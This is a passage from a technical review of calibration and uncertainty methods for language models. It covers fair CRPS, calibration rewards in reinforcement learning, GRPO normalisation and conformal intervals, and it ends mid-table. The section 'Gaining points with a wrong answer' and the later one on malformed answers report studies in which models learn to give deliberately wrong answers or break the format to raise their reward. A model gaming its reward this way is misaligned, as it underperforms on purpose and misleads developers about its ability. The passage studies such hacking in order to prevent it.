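The remedy is to divide the sum of differences by K(K − 1) instead of K²:

fair CRPS = (1/K) Σ |xₖ − y| − (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σ Σ |xₖ − xⱼ|.

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score fair if it rewards sets whose members behave as though they came from the same distribution as the truth. The adjusted CRPS is fair in this sense, but the standard CRPS is not. *Ensemble forecasts*, a guide to the scoringrules software, explains that someone who must make a decision using only the sampled values should still score those values as they are, with the standard CRPS. Training is different because it aims to improve the distribution that produces the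 values.

A weakness of the fair score is that if all but one of the answers equal the truth, the last one can take any value without affecting the score. With a truth of 5, the answers 5, 5 and 500 have a fair CRPS of zero, while their standard CRPS is 55. Lang and colleagues avoided this in their weather model by blending 95% fair CRPS with 5% standard CRPS, which gives the same answers a score of 2.75.

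With very few rollouts, the fair score can also give one-sided credits. In the example with 3, 4 and 8, it gives −0.33 to each of the two nearer answers and 0.67 to the 8. Such credits would push the model in the right direction on average, but those from a single set of three would be noisy.

The members must also be independent draws. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows that the fair score can reward overly wide forecasts when a correction method lets members influence one another. Separately sampled rollouts are independent. If a model wrote all 12 numbers in one reply, each could depend on the earlier ones, and the fair score might encourage too much spread.

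Switching to the fair version would be easy, but it would not make the answers three to eight times as widely spread. Overfitting is a more likely cause of most of the gap. Each training input has a single correct value, which the model can memorise and repeat every time. The training runs used 256 inputs per step for up to 300 steps. The dataset for dissolving energy has only 642 molecules, according to *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), so a full run would show the model each training molecule more than 100 times. Choosing the checkpoint that does best on validation data limits overfitting, but Laves and colleagues found that even the checkpoint with the lowest validation error considerably understated its uncertainty.

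### Other ways to preserve or predict spread

Park and colleagues also compared their reward with simpler alternatives. Some supplement the squared-error reward with a bonus for varied answers, while others attach a new output layer that predicts a distribution directly. The table shows rank correlation for the code tasks (higher is better) and typical error for two of the molecule tasks (lower is better).

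| Objective | Running time | Memory | Dissolving energy | Lipophilicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error reward | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.561 | 0.822 |
| Same, with variance bonus | 0.59 | 0.93 | 2.388 | 0.807 |
| Same, with entropy bonus | 0.52 | 0.93 | 2.424 | 0.828 |
| Output layer with CRPS | 0.58 | 0.67 | 2.866 | 0.907 |
| Output layer with pinball loss | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.972 | 0.920 |
| Distribution-aware reward | 0.66 | 0.96 | 2.360 | 0.776 |

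The variance bonus achieved most of the improvement in accuracy on dissolving energy and about a third of it on lipophilicity. But it doesn't lead to honest intervals, because no value of its weight λ makes the correct spread the best one. If the bonus is λ times the variance of the answers, the part of the expected reward that depends on spread is (λ − 1)Var(X). This is highest at zero spread when λ is below 1, and it always increases with spread when λ is above 1.

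The leave-one-out credits also seem to matter. A version that kept the CRPS but replaced these credits with a comparison to the group average reached 0.62 on running times, against 0.66 for the full method. On lipophilicity the difference was tiny (0.781 against 0.776).

The 0.920 and 0.822 on lipophilicity come from different kinds of training. The squared-error reward updated the language model itself, while Park and colleagues describe the pinball version as a "value head", which in their setup is a small network that takes fixed summaries from a frozen model as input. This difference may explain why pinball loss did poorly here, even though it gave more accurate estimates than squared error in all three markets of the price-prediction study.

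On the code tasks, their value head trained with squared error reached a rank correlation of 0.23 on running times, far below the pinball head's 0.58, and 0.65 on memory, slightly above the pinball head's 0.62. Pinball loss was therefore not consistently worse than squared error when the same kind of head was trained with each. Vedula and colleagues, who adapted the language model along with its quantile layer, also got very poor results when they applied pinball loss to fixed summaries.

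Dataset size may be another reason. Even the smallest dataset in the price study had 8,000 listings, while the lipophilicity dataset has 4,200 molecules and the solubility dataset 1,128, according to *MoleculeNet* (2017). A new output layer starts with random weights and must be trained from scratch on these examples, whereas a language model can already write plausible numbers. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the pinball head also did badly on the memory task, which had 6,000 training programs, not far below the 8,000 listings in the smallest price dataset.

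The choice of measure could also contribute. The typical error on the molecule tasks is the root-mean-square error, which favours predictions of the mean. The price study measured percentage errors, which better suit a median learned from logarithms of prices. Neither measure captures how often an interval contains the truth, which a pinball layer is meant to get right. A better comparison would adapt the same language model with each objective and report the coverage and interval score of the raw intervals.

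## Rewarding a model for the forecast it states

The distribution-aware reward helps only users who sample many answers and measure their spread. Most users read a single answer, so developers have also tried rewarding the uncertainty a model states in that answer. Nearly all of this work concerns probabilities rather than intervals. Once the outcome is known, a program grades the stated probability with a proper scoring rule, and the grade is the reward for that rollout.

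### Adding a Brier term to the reward for correctness

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident guess then costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracted the Brier score, the squared gap between q and the result. Their method, RLCR, gives

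1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

This reward provably encourages both honesty and accuracy. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that many questions were hard to answer. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

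| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate would get these scores if its stated confidence were always 100%. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

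A model could get much of this improvement without knowing which of its answers are wrong. If it is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62% confidence, its Brier score is 0.235, which is most of the way from 0.37 to 0.21. RLCR also taught the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones better, since the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On the unfamiliar datasets, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

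### Five scoring rules compared

The same forecast optimizes every strictly proper rule, but a model trained for a limited time may not reach it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. They changed only the reward, using the Brier score, the logarithmic score, the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family, which concentrate the penalty on chosen parts of the probability scale.

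| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

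All five rewards improved the forecasts. The first four gave similar results, and their small differences may be due to chance, because Turtel and colleagues trained only one model per reward in the main comparison. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed.

Beta(8,8) did clearly worse on calibration, probably because it weights errors around a probability of 50% about 1,300 times as heavily as errors around 10%. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many good forecasts are low probabilities, which this rule hardly distinguishes from one another.

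The reward can also affect how a model looks for evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search news articles before forecasting and rewarded it with the Brier score. To separate searching from forecasting, they gave fixed sets of articles to several models. The articles that the trained model had found improved these models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from better turning evidence into probabilities.

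### Why the rewards are centred but not divided

Turtel and colleagues subtract the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that divisor depends on the group's forecasts and the outcome. Dividing by it can therefore change which forecast gets the highest reward on average.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and two rollouts state 70% and 90%. Both are off by ten points, so a fair reward should favour neither. Under the Brier score, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't. Weighted by the chances of 80% and 20%, these differences cancel. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. The 90% forecast then gets the higher reward 80% of the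 time and the lower reward 20% of the time, by the same margin, so training pushes the model's forecasts upwards. The same happens with any pair of higher forecasts.

Larger groups have the same problem. Ye and colleagues derived a formula for which probability the divided reward favours. For this event, it gives a target of 94% when the rollouts cluster around 80%, and the target rises to 98% once they cluster around 94%.

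Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this runaway when they trained Qwen3-4B with a logarithmic reward to predict whether disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the miscalibration. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern for world events with both the Brier and the logarithmic score.

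### The nearest numeric case: speed-ups of GPU programs

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, used this kind of training to forecast a quantity. Their model reads two versions of a program for a graphics processor and predicts how much faster the second one runs. It divides 100% probability among eight ranges of speed-up, much as Haran and colleagues had people do, rather than stating an interval.

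Khan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with 1 point for making the correct range the most probable, plus 1 minus the CRPS. With eight ranges, the CRPS is

CRPS = (1/7) Σ (Fₖ − Hₖ)², for k = 1 to 7,

where Fₖ is the probability that the model gives to the first k ranges, and Hₖ is 1 if the true range is among them and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a Brier term, which ignores the order of the ranges, and with the point for correctness alone. Forecast error is the average gap between the predicted and measured speed-up, so 0.64 means that a prediction of 2 times as fast might turn out to be 2.64.

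| Reward | Calibration error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correct range only | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correct range and CRPS | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correct range and Brier | 0.335 | 0.773 |

CRPS reduced the calibration error slightly less than the correctness reward alone did, and the forecast error rose under all three rewards. The relative size of the terms may explain the apparently poor result for CRPS. A model that puts all its probability one range away from the truth loses a full point under the Brier term but only 1/7 of a point under the CRPS term. The point for correctness therefore outweighs the CRPS term for this most common kind of mistake.

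The calibration measure also uses only the most probable range, while the CRPS is computed from the whole distribution. The study's three main metrics don't include the coverage of a central 90% range, which the eight probabilities would have provided. The training and test programs came from the same six tasks, so the results are weak evidence about calibration on new tasks.

### Gaining points with a wrong answer

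RLCR works because its two terms are in the right proportion. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that other proportions can reward deliberately wrong answers. If a developer doubles the Brier term to improve calibration, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. With a logarithmic term of weight 1 instead, that threshold rises to about 65%.

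Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and give conditions that rule it out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The conditions are

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches zero.

The first condition encourages honesty. If h(c) is the common value of the two ratios, the expected reward pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c) has slope h(c)(c − p). When h is negative, the reward rises until the stated confidence reaches p and then falls. When h is zero, other reports can tie with the honest one. The second condition encourages effort. For an honest model, the expected reward grows with p at the rate f − g. This gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, a higher p never lowers the expected reward. The doubled Brier term fails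 this condition because, at zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly after training on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
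| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier term eliminated a larger share of right answers on harder questions. In some cases, the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems. On another set, the doubled Brier term had hardly any effect, so a model trained with an incentive to cheat doesn't always learn to do so.

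Another safeguard is to fix the answer before scoring the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward for the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given. Only the tokens that state the confidence count as actions, so the model can't raise its reward by changing its answer.

### The interval score as a reward

The hacking that Tan and colleagues describe wouldn't arise in the same form if the reward were the negative of the interval score. A model that states confidence in its own answer can make sure the answer is wrong by giving one it knows is false. A model forecasting the silver deficit can't control the outcome, so its best strategy is to learn as much as possible and report its 5% and 95% quantiles.

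Suppose a model's belief about the silver deficit is a bell curve with a mean of 120 million ounces and a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the reward for four possible 90% intervals, first for the actual deficit of 117.6 and then on average over the model's belief.

| Stated interval | Chance of containing the truth | Reward if the deficit is 117.6 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 to 130 | 38% | −20 | −178 |
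| 100 to 140 | 68% | −40 | −107 |
| 87 to 153 | 90% | −66 | −83 |
| 60 to 180 | 99.7% | −120 | −120 |

The honest interval, 87 to 153, has the best average reward. But the narrower interval, 100 to 140, gets a better reward for 71% of the possible outcomes, including the actual one. The model has to learn the correct width from large penalties on a minority of outcomes, so training needs many questions, and a short run may reward intervals that are too narrow.

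Dividing by the standard deviation would be especially harmful here, because it removes the size of those penalties. In a group of two, the interval from 100 to 140 would win most comparisons with the honest one. The effect in a large group can be estimated by assuming that both bounds vary independently and by the same small amount. Raising the upper bound by one unit loses 1 point if the truth lies below it and gains 19 if the truth lies above it. Without division, the gains and losses balance when the truth has a 5% chance of lying beyond each bound. Division shrinks the gain to about 1, and the loss when the truth is inside the interval to about 0.7, so the balance moves to roughly 30% beyond each bound. The model would learn to state "90%" intervals that contain the truth about 40% of the time.

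### Large penalties and units

Without the division, questions about very large quantities would dominate training unless the developer took logarithms first, as Qin and Andriushchenko do when grading intervals. A developer could also divide each score by a scale chosen before anyone samples answers or knows the outcome.

Even on the logarithmic scale, the penalty has no upper limit. Suppose seven of eight rollouts receive a penalty of about 2, and the eighth receives 140 because the model confused millions with billions. The average is about 19, so the seven sensible intervals are all about 17 points better than average. The model should learn how wide to make its intervals from the differences among those seven, but these are a point or less and hardly affect the update.

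Capping the score makes the rule improper. With a cap of 100 in the silver example, the honest interval has an average score of 69 and the interval from 100 to 140 has one of 57, so the capped score favors the narrower interval. This happens because the score stops depending on the size of a miss once it reaches the cap. It is safer to clip the bounds and the true value to a wide range, fixed in advance, before computing the score. Clipping preserves the order of the quantiles, so honest bounds remain the best choice. Requiring the model to state its unit, and converting it in code, would prevent some of the mistakes.

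### Malformed answers

The developer also has to assign a reward to replies that contain no readable forecast. Turtel and colleagues make it at least as bad as the reward for the worst valid forecast. They assign −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the logarithmic score. They restrict probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst logarithmic score for a valid forecast is about −6.9.

No fixed penalty for a malformed reply can be worse than the score of every valid interval, because the interval score has no upper limit. If the penalty is too mild, the model can avoid hard questions by breaking the format. For a bell-shaped belief on the logarithmic scale, the honest interval has an expected score of about 4.1 times the standard deviation. With a penalty of 8 points, a malformed reply would therefore score better than the honest interval whenever one standard deviation is more than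 a factor of about seven, as it is for many Fermi questions.

Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, faced this problem with single-number answers about food and prices. When the reward was the negative absolute error, they gave unreadable answers −500, based on the largest errors of the untrained model. They also tried a bounded reward that falls towards zero as the error grows, so they could give unreadable answers zero. Restricting the interval score to a fixed range would allow a similar solution, because the worst possible score would be known.

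### Answers the model has memorised

As with the pinball loss, a model that has memorized the answers to its training questions gets the most reward by giving intervals of almost no width. It may then learn to give narrow intervals in general. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve and are half as large on the training questions as on new ones. If it learns the width that gives 90% coverage on the training questions, its intervals will contain the truth on only 59% of new questions.

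A model can memorise answers from its original training data or from repeated passes over the same questions. Ye and colleagues avoided the first problem by using only events from August 2025 or later, after the release of the model they trained. Turtel and colleagues largely avoided the second, since their 200 training steps of 32 examples each covered less than one pass over their questions. Xu and colleagues recommend testing on questions that were still unresolved during training. Developers training a model to give intervals should also track coverage on such questions throughout the run, because falling coverage alongside a rising training reward would be a clear sign of memorisation.

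### No direct test so far

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model's stated intervals with the interval score or the pinball loss. A related reward appears in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026), but for a model that works on tables of data. It combines the interval score with five other terms, including separate ones for width and coverage. Such additions can change which interval is best. For example, if the only added term were a penalty equal to the interval's width, the total penalty on width would double, and the best interval would be an 80% one instead of a 90% one.

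A language model may also need preparation before this training can work, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. If every rollout contains a similarly narrow interval, there is no wide one to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this limitation for stated confidence and addresses it by first fine-tuning the model on examples with a better range of confidence values. For intervals, the examples could have widths taken from conformal correction. However, Damani and colleagues found that a short round of fine-tuning before RLCR gave the best calibration on mathematics but reduced accuracy on other subjects.

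The fairest comparison for a trained model would be the untrained model with its intervals conformally widened. Xu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can get credit for fixing a distortion that a simpler method would also fix. If a model's intervals are too narrow by the same factor everywhere, a few hundred questions with known answers are enough to correct them without training. Reinforcement learning would be worth using if it produced a better interval score on new questions than that correction, by making intervals wider where the model's errors are larger.

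## Conformal intervals around language-model ratings, and the limits of the guarantee

Developers often use a language model to grade texts on a numeric scale. Grading is a convenient test of conformal correction because human ratings of the same texts serve as the true answers. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned the model's grades into intervals that should contain the human rating 90% of the time.

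Their two larger datasets, SummEval and DialSumm, contain 1,600 and 1,400 summaries. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the target was the average of the three ratings. Four smaller datasets of about 200 examples each have whole-number ratings of reasoning quality. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further.

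Each judge wrote a grade rather than an interval. Sheng and colleagues recorded the log-probabilities that the judge gave to the grades 1 to 5 at the point where it wrote its grade, and most of the nine conformal methods they compared took these five numbers as input.

### Conformalized quantile regression

The simplest conformal method puts the same margin around every grade, so all its intervals are equally wide. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from intervals that already vary in width. It uses the pinball loss to train a small model that predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles of the human rating, here from the five log-probabilities. It then uses calibration examples to find a margin, Q, and moves both quantiles outwards by Q, as Epstein and colleagues did with the stated bounds on FermiEval.

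Suppose Q is 0.3. Predicted quantiles of 3.2 and 4.4 then become an interval from 2.9 to 4.7. For a text that is harder to grade, quantiles of 2.1 and 4.4 become an interval from 1.8 to 4.7. The pinball loss produces the differences in width, and the conformal step guarantees the average coverage.

The table shows coverage and average width for four of the methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge. LVD gives more weight to calibration texts that resemble the new one. R2CCP and CHR divide the scale into small bins and predict a probability for each. R2CCP keeps the values whose predicted density is high enough, and CHR searches for the shortest interval with enough probability. CosmosQA is one of the small reasoning datasets. The widest possible interval on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points wide.

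| Method | Coherence: coverage | After rounding | Width | CosmosQA: coverage | After rounding | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 93% | 95% | 2.87 | 95% | 95% | 3.53 |
| LVD | 90% | 94% | 2.73 | 84% | 92% | 3.10 |
| R2CCP | 90% | 93% | 2.62 | 86% | 89% | 2.96 |
| CHR | 83% | 88% | 2.41 | 73% | 82% | 2.54 |

The intervals for coherence cover well over half the scale, and CQR's intervals for CosmosQA cover nearly all of it. The intervals for consistency and fluency are much narrower, with average widths of 0.69 and 0.92 for R2CCP, perhaps because human ratings vary little on those two qualities. The study's main comparison omits a baseline that gives every text the same range, which would show how much the judge's grades contribute.

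The interval's midpoint was also a better estimate than the judge's own grade. GPT-4o mini's fluency grades were off by 1.98 points on average, compared with 0.49 for the midpoints of R2CCP's intervals. Most of this gain came from correcting grades that were too high or too low overall. The midpoints' rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.33, hardly better than the 0.32 for an average of the grades weighted by the judge's probabilities.

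### Fitting bounds to a rating scale

An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole-number rating, 3. Shrinking the interval to 3 leaves coverage unchanged, because no rating can fall in the parts removed. Expanding it to the range 2 to 4 adds two possible ratings, so coverage can rise but cannot fall. The same reasoning applies to an average of three ratings, whose possible values are a third of a point apart.

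Sheng and colleagues' formula narrows the intervals, which cannot raise coverage. Yet coverage rose in almost every setting while the average width barely changed. They must have widened some intervals, most likely by rounding each bound to the nearest possible rating. The widening brought in many ratings that had fallen just outside.

### Results below the guaranteed level

Conformal methods guarantee at least 90% coverage on average over random splits, so CHR's 73% coverage on CosmosQA should not occur. Sheng and colleagues averaged over 30 random splits, which would normally bring the result within about two points of the expected coverage. They suggest that the reasoning datasets were too small for good calibration. But a small calibration set makes coverage vary more from split to split without lowering the average.

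A more likely cause is that some methods used the same examples to fit their models and compute their calibration scores. A model's errors are smaller on examples it was fitted to, so the intervals come out too narrow. The study describes only a calibration half and a test half, with no separate training set. R2CCP's coverage also rose towards 90% as the calibration set grew, which fits this explanation because larger datasets are harder to overfit. CQR covered more than 90% in every setting, perhaps because the software package Sheng and colleagues used for it fits and calibrates on separate examples.

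*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, September 2026) extended the approach to several judges. The method averages the judges' lower bounds and their upper bounds, giving more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others. The averaged interval has no guarantee of its own, so Liu applies a second conformal step to it, using another 10% of the data.

Liu proves that the final intervals have at least 90% coverage, but the published results do not fit the proof. On CosmosQA, the combined CHR intervals contained 74.0% of the ratings, close to the 74.1% average of the three judges' separate figures (73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%). The other combined results are also close to the plain average of the three judges' figures, in both width and coverage. A working second step would have widened the CHR intervals until they covered about 90% of the ratings. The results therefore don't show that combining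 judges improves the intervals.

### Predicting quality scores without a conformal step

*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PIE, a benchmark for predicting the quality score a text will receive. It covers 11 datasets, including summaries, translations and code. For each text by Llama 3.2 11B, a method must predict the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 95% interval, without seeing the reference answer on which the score depends.

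One method had the model write three answers to each request and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the score from how similar the answers were. Its typical error was 0.14, and its 95% intervals contained about 79% of the scores. Asking Llama directly for a score and an interval, with 4 to 16 worked examples in the prompt, gave an error of 0.22 to 0.23, and its intervals contained only about 44% of the scores in the reported results.

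Sample spread was therefore a better guide than the stated interval, but it was still overconfident. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with the model's stated confidence, the forest's 95% intervals contained only 6% to 16% of the scores. They attribute much of the overconfidence to the random forest. Its intervals depend on how much the trees disagree, and trees can agree closely on the average score for a type of text even when individual scores vary widely. A conformal step would correct this, but a finite 95% interval would require at least 19 calibration examples in addition to the 16 training examples that were enough for stable predictions.

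### Coverage on average and coverage by group

Even when every step is correct, the conformal guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. Suppose a judge grades equal numbers of short and long texts, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 points on short texts and 0.8 on long ones. With many calibration examples and a 90% target, plain split conformal prediction adds the same margin of about 1.05 points for every text, which covers 99% of the short texts and 81% of the long ones.

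Average coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. But in a batch of 2,000 texts, about 190 of the 200 misses are on long texts, where a user most needs a wide interval as a warning. Separate margins of 0.66 and 1.32 points would cover 90% of each group, and the average margin would be slightly smaller.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured such differences on a related task in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. Their method breaks a model's text into claims and removes the uncertain ones to reach 80% coverage, meaning that 80% of texts have no false claims left. The table shows results for Gemma-3 12B on five of the eight subjects.

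| Subject | One threshold for all | Separate threshold for each subject | Threshold adapted to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Events | 74.0% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Adapting the threshold does not require knowing the subject. A small network, trained with the pinball loss, predicts a suitable threshold from a numerical summary of the prompt. A conformal step then uses other data to set one correction factor for all the predictions. The guarantee of average coverage holds even if the network predicts poorly, but it does not extend to each subject separately.

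Better coverage on the hard subjects required removing more claims. For artworks, the filter removed 81% of claims with a single threshold and about 88% with either of the other methods. With numeric predictions, better coverage on hard questions similarly requires wider intervals.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

A user would ideally want 90% coverage on every input. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this from a finite set of examples unless its intervals are uselessly wide.

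Without assumptions, the answer to a question that isn't among the calibration examples could be 5 or 5 million. The calibration data would be the same either way, so the method can't adjust its interval to the answer. To guarantee 90% coverage for that question whatever its answer, the interval must contain each possible answer at least 90% of the time. If answers have no upper limit, the interval's average width is infinite.

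On a rating scale from 1 to 5, the interval would have to contain every point of the scale with at least 90% probability, so its average width would be at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points. Mixing whole-range and empty intervals, which ignores the text, achieves the same average width.

The argument holds only if we make no assumptions. If we assume that similar texts have similar errors, a method can learn from neighbouring examples, as LVD does, but its coverage for each input is then only as reliable as that assumption.

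### Guarantees for chosen groups

Groups of questions avoid the problem because a large enough group will have members in the calibration data. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe the range of possible guarantees with one equation. Let C be 1 if the interval contains the truth and 0 otherwise, and let f be any function of the input. Exact 90% coverage for every input is equivalent to

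E[ f(input) × (C − 0.9) ] = 0 for every f.

If f is always 1, the equation means only that average coverage is 90%. If f is 1 for long texts and 0 for the rest, it means that coverage on long texts is 90%. Requiring the equation to hold for every possible f makes the intervals uselessly wide again, so a developer chooses a limited set of functions, such as one for each subject and one for each range of text lengths.

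The method then uses the pinball loss to fit a threshold that can differ between these groups. It includes the new question in the fit by trying the possible values of its unknown score. If the groups don't overlap, this gives much the same result as calibrating each group separately. The method also handles overlapping groups, such as long texts and medical texts.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people. They removed claims from each biography, aiming to leave at most three false ones. With ordinary split conformal prediction, the error rate changed with the number of visits to the person's Wikipedia page. When the method used groups based on page visits, the error rate stayed close to the target for both famous and obscure people. It kept more claims about famous people than about obscure ones.

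Small groups make the guarantee less useful. A group needs at least nine calibration examples for its 90% interval to be finite. With 20 examples, coverage averaged across calibration sets is at least 90%, but about one calibration set in fourteen produces intervals that cover less than 80% of the group. The guarantee also applies only to the groups the developer chose, so coverage can be right for long texts as a whole but too low for long legal texts.

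Cherian and colleagues also describe lowering the stated level on hard questions instead of widening the intervals. In a simulation, they limited every interval to a length of 500 and let the method lower the stated level where necessary. The stated levels closely matched the actual coverage. In the example with short and long texts, the judge's interval for a long text could keep its margin of 1.05 points if it were labelled an 81% interval.

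### When the questions change

A forecaster calibrates on past questions and answers future ones, so the two sets are not exchangeable. If the mix of texts in the example shifts to 80% long ones, coverage with the single margin falls from 90% to about 85%. Separate margins for the two groups would prevent that drop, but if every error doubled, they would cover only 59% of each group.

Economic shocks can have this effect on forecasts. Replacing the language model with a newer version can too, because the old model's errors may be a poor guide to the new one's.

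Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, responds by changing the level at which it builds each interval. It keeps a working error rate αₜ, which starts at or near the target α, and updates it after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. After one miss, the rate falls from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is a 94.5% interval. A second miss in a row lowers the rate to 0.01, which gives a 99% interval. A third pushes the rate below zero, and the method then returns an interval that includes all possible values.

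The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After N questions,

(share of misses) − α = (α₁ − αₙ₊₁) / (γN), with n = N.

The working rate can never move more than γ below 0 or above 1, because an interval of all possible values always hits and an empty one always misses. The share of misses therefore differs from the target by at most

( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γN),

the bound that Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström give. With the numbers above, this is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 questions but 19 points after 100, so the guarantee says little about a short series of forecasts.

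Because the proof does not require conformal intervals, a developer could apply the rule directly to a language model's stated intervals by changing the level in the prompt. This would fail for a model that ignores the requested level. GPT-4o-mini's intervals on FermiEval missed about 37% of the time at every level. To reduce the misses to 10% overall, the rule would have to replace about 73% of the stated intervals with infinite ones. Building the intervals from the model's past errors is safer because the quantiles of those errors change with the level.

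The rule can adjust intervals only after an outcome is known, which is another difficulty for language-model forecasts. A model may answer hundreds of questions that all resolve months later, and the rule could not use the outcome of one to adjust the interval for another.

### A test on economic forecasts

In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) compared seven methods on 48 economic and financial series, 28 of them inflation rates in Europe. All seven methods used the same forecasts, which came from a conventional machine-learning model rather than a language model. The target was 90% coverage.

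The table shows six of the methods. The rolling method recalibrates on recent errors. The fully adaptive method combines several versions of the update rule with different step sizes, while the strongly adaptive one combines versions that cover different stretches of time. Oancea's own method also gives more weight to past errors from conditions similar to current ones. The last column gives each method's average rank by interval score across the series, where 1 is the best.

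| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 80% | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 | 5.56 |
| Rolling | 84.1% | 65.5% | 16 | 5.52 |
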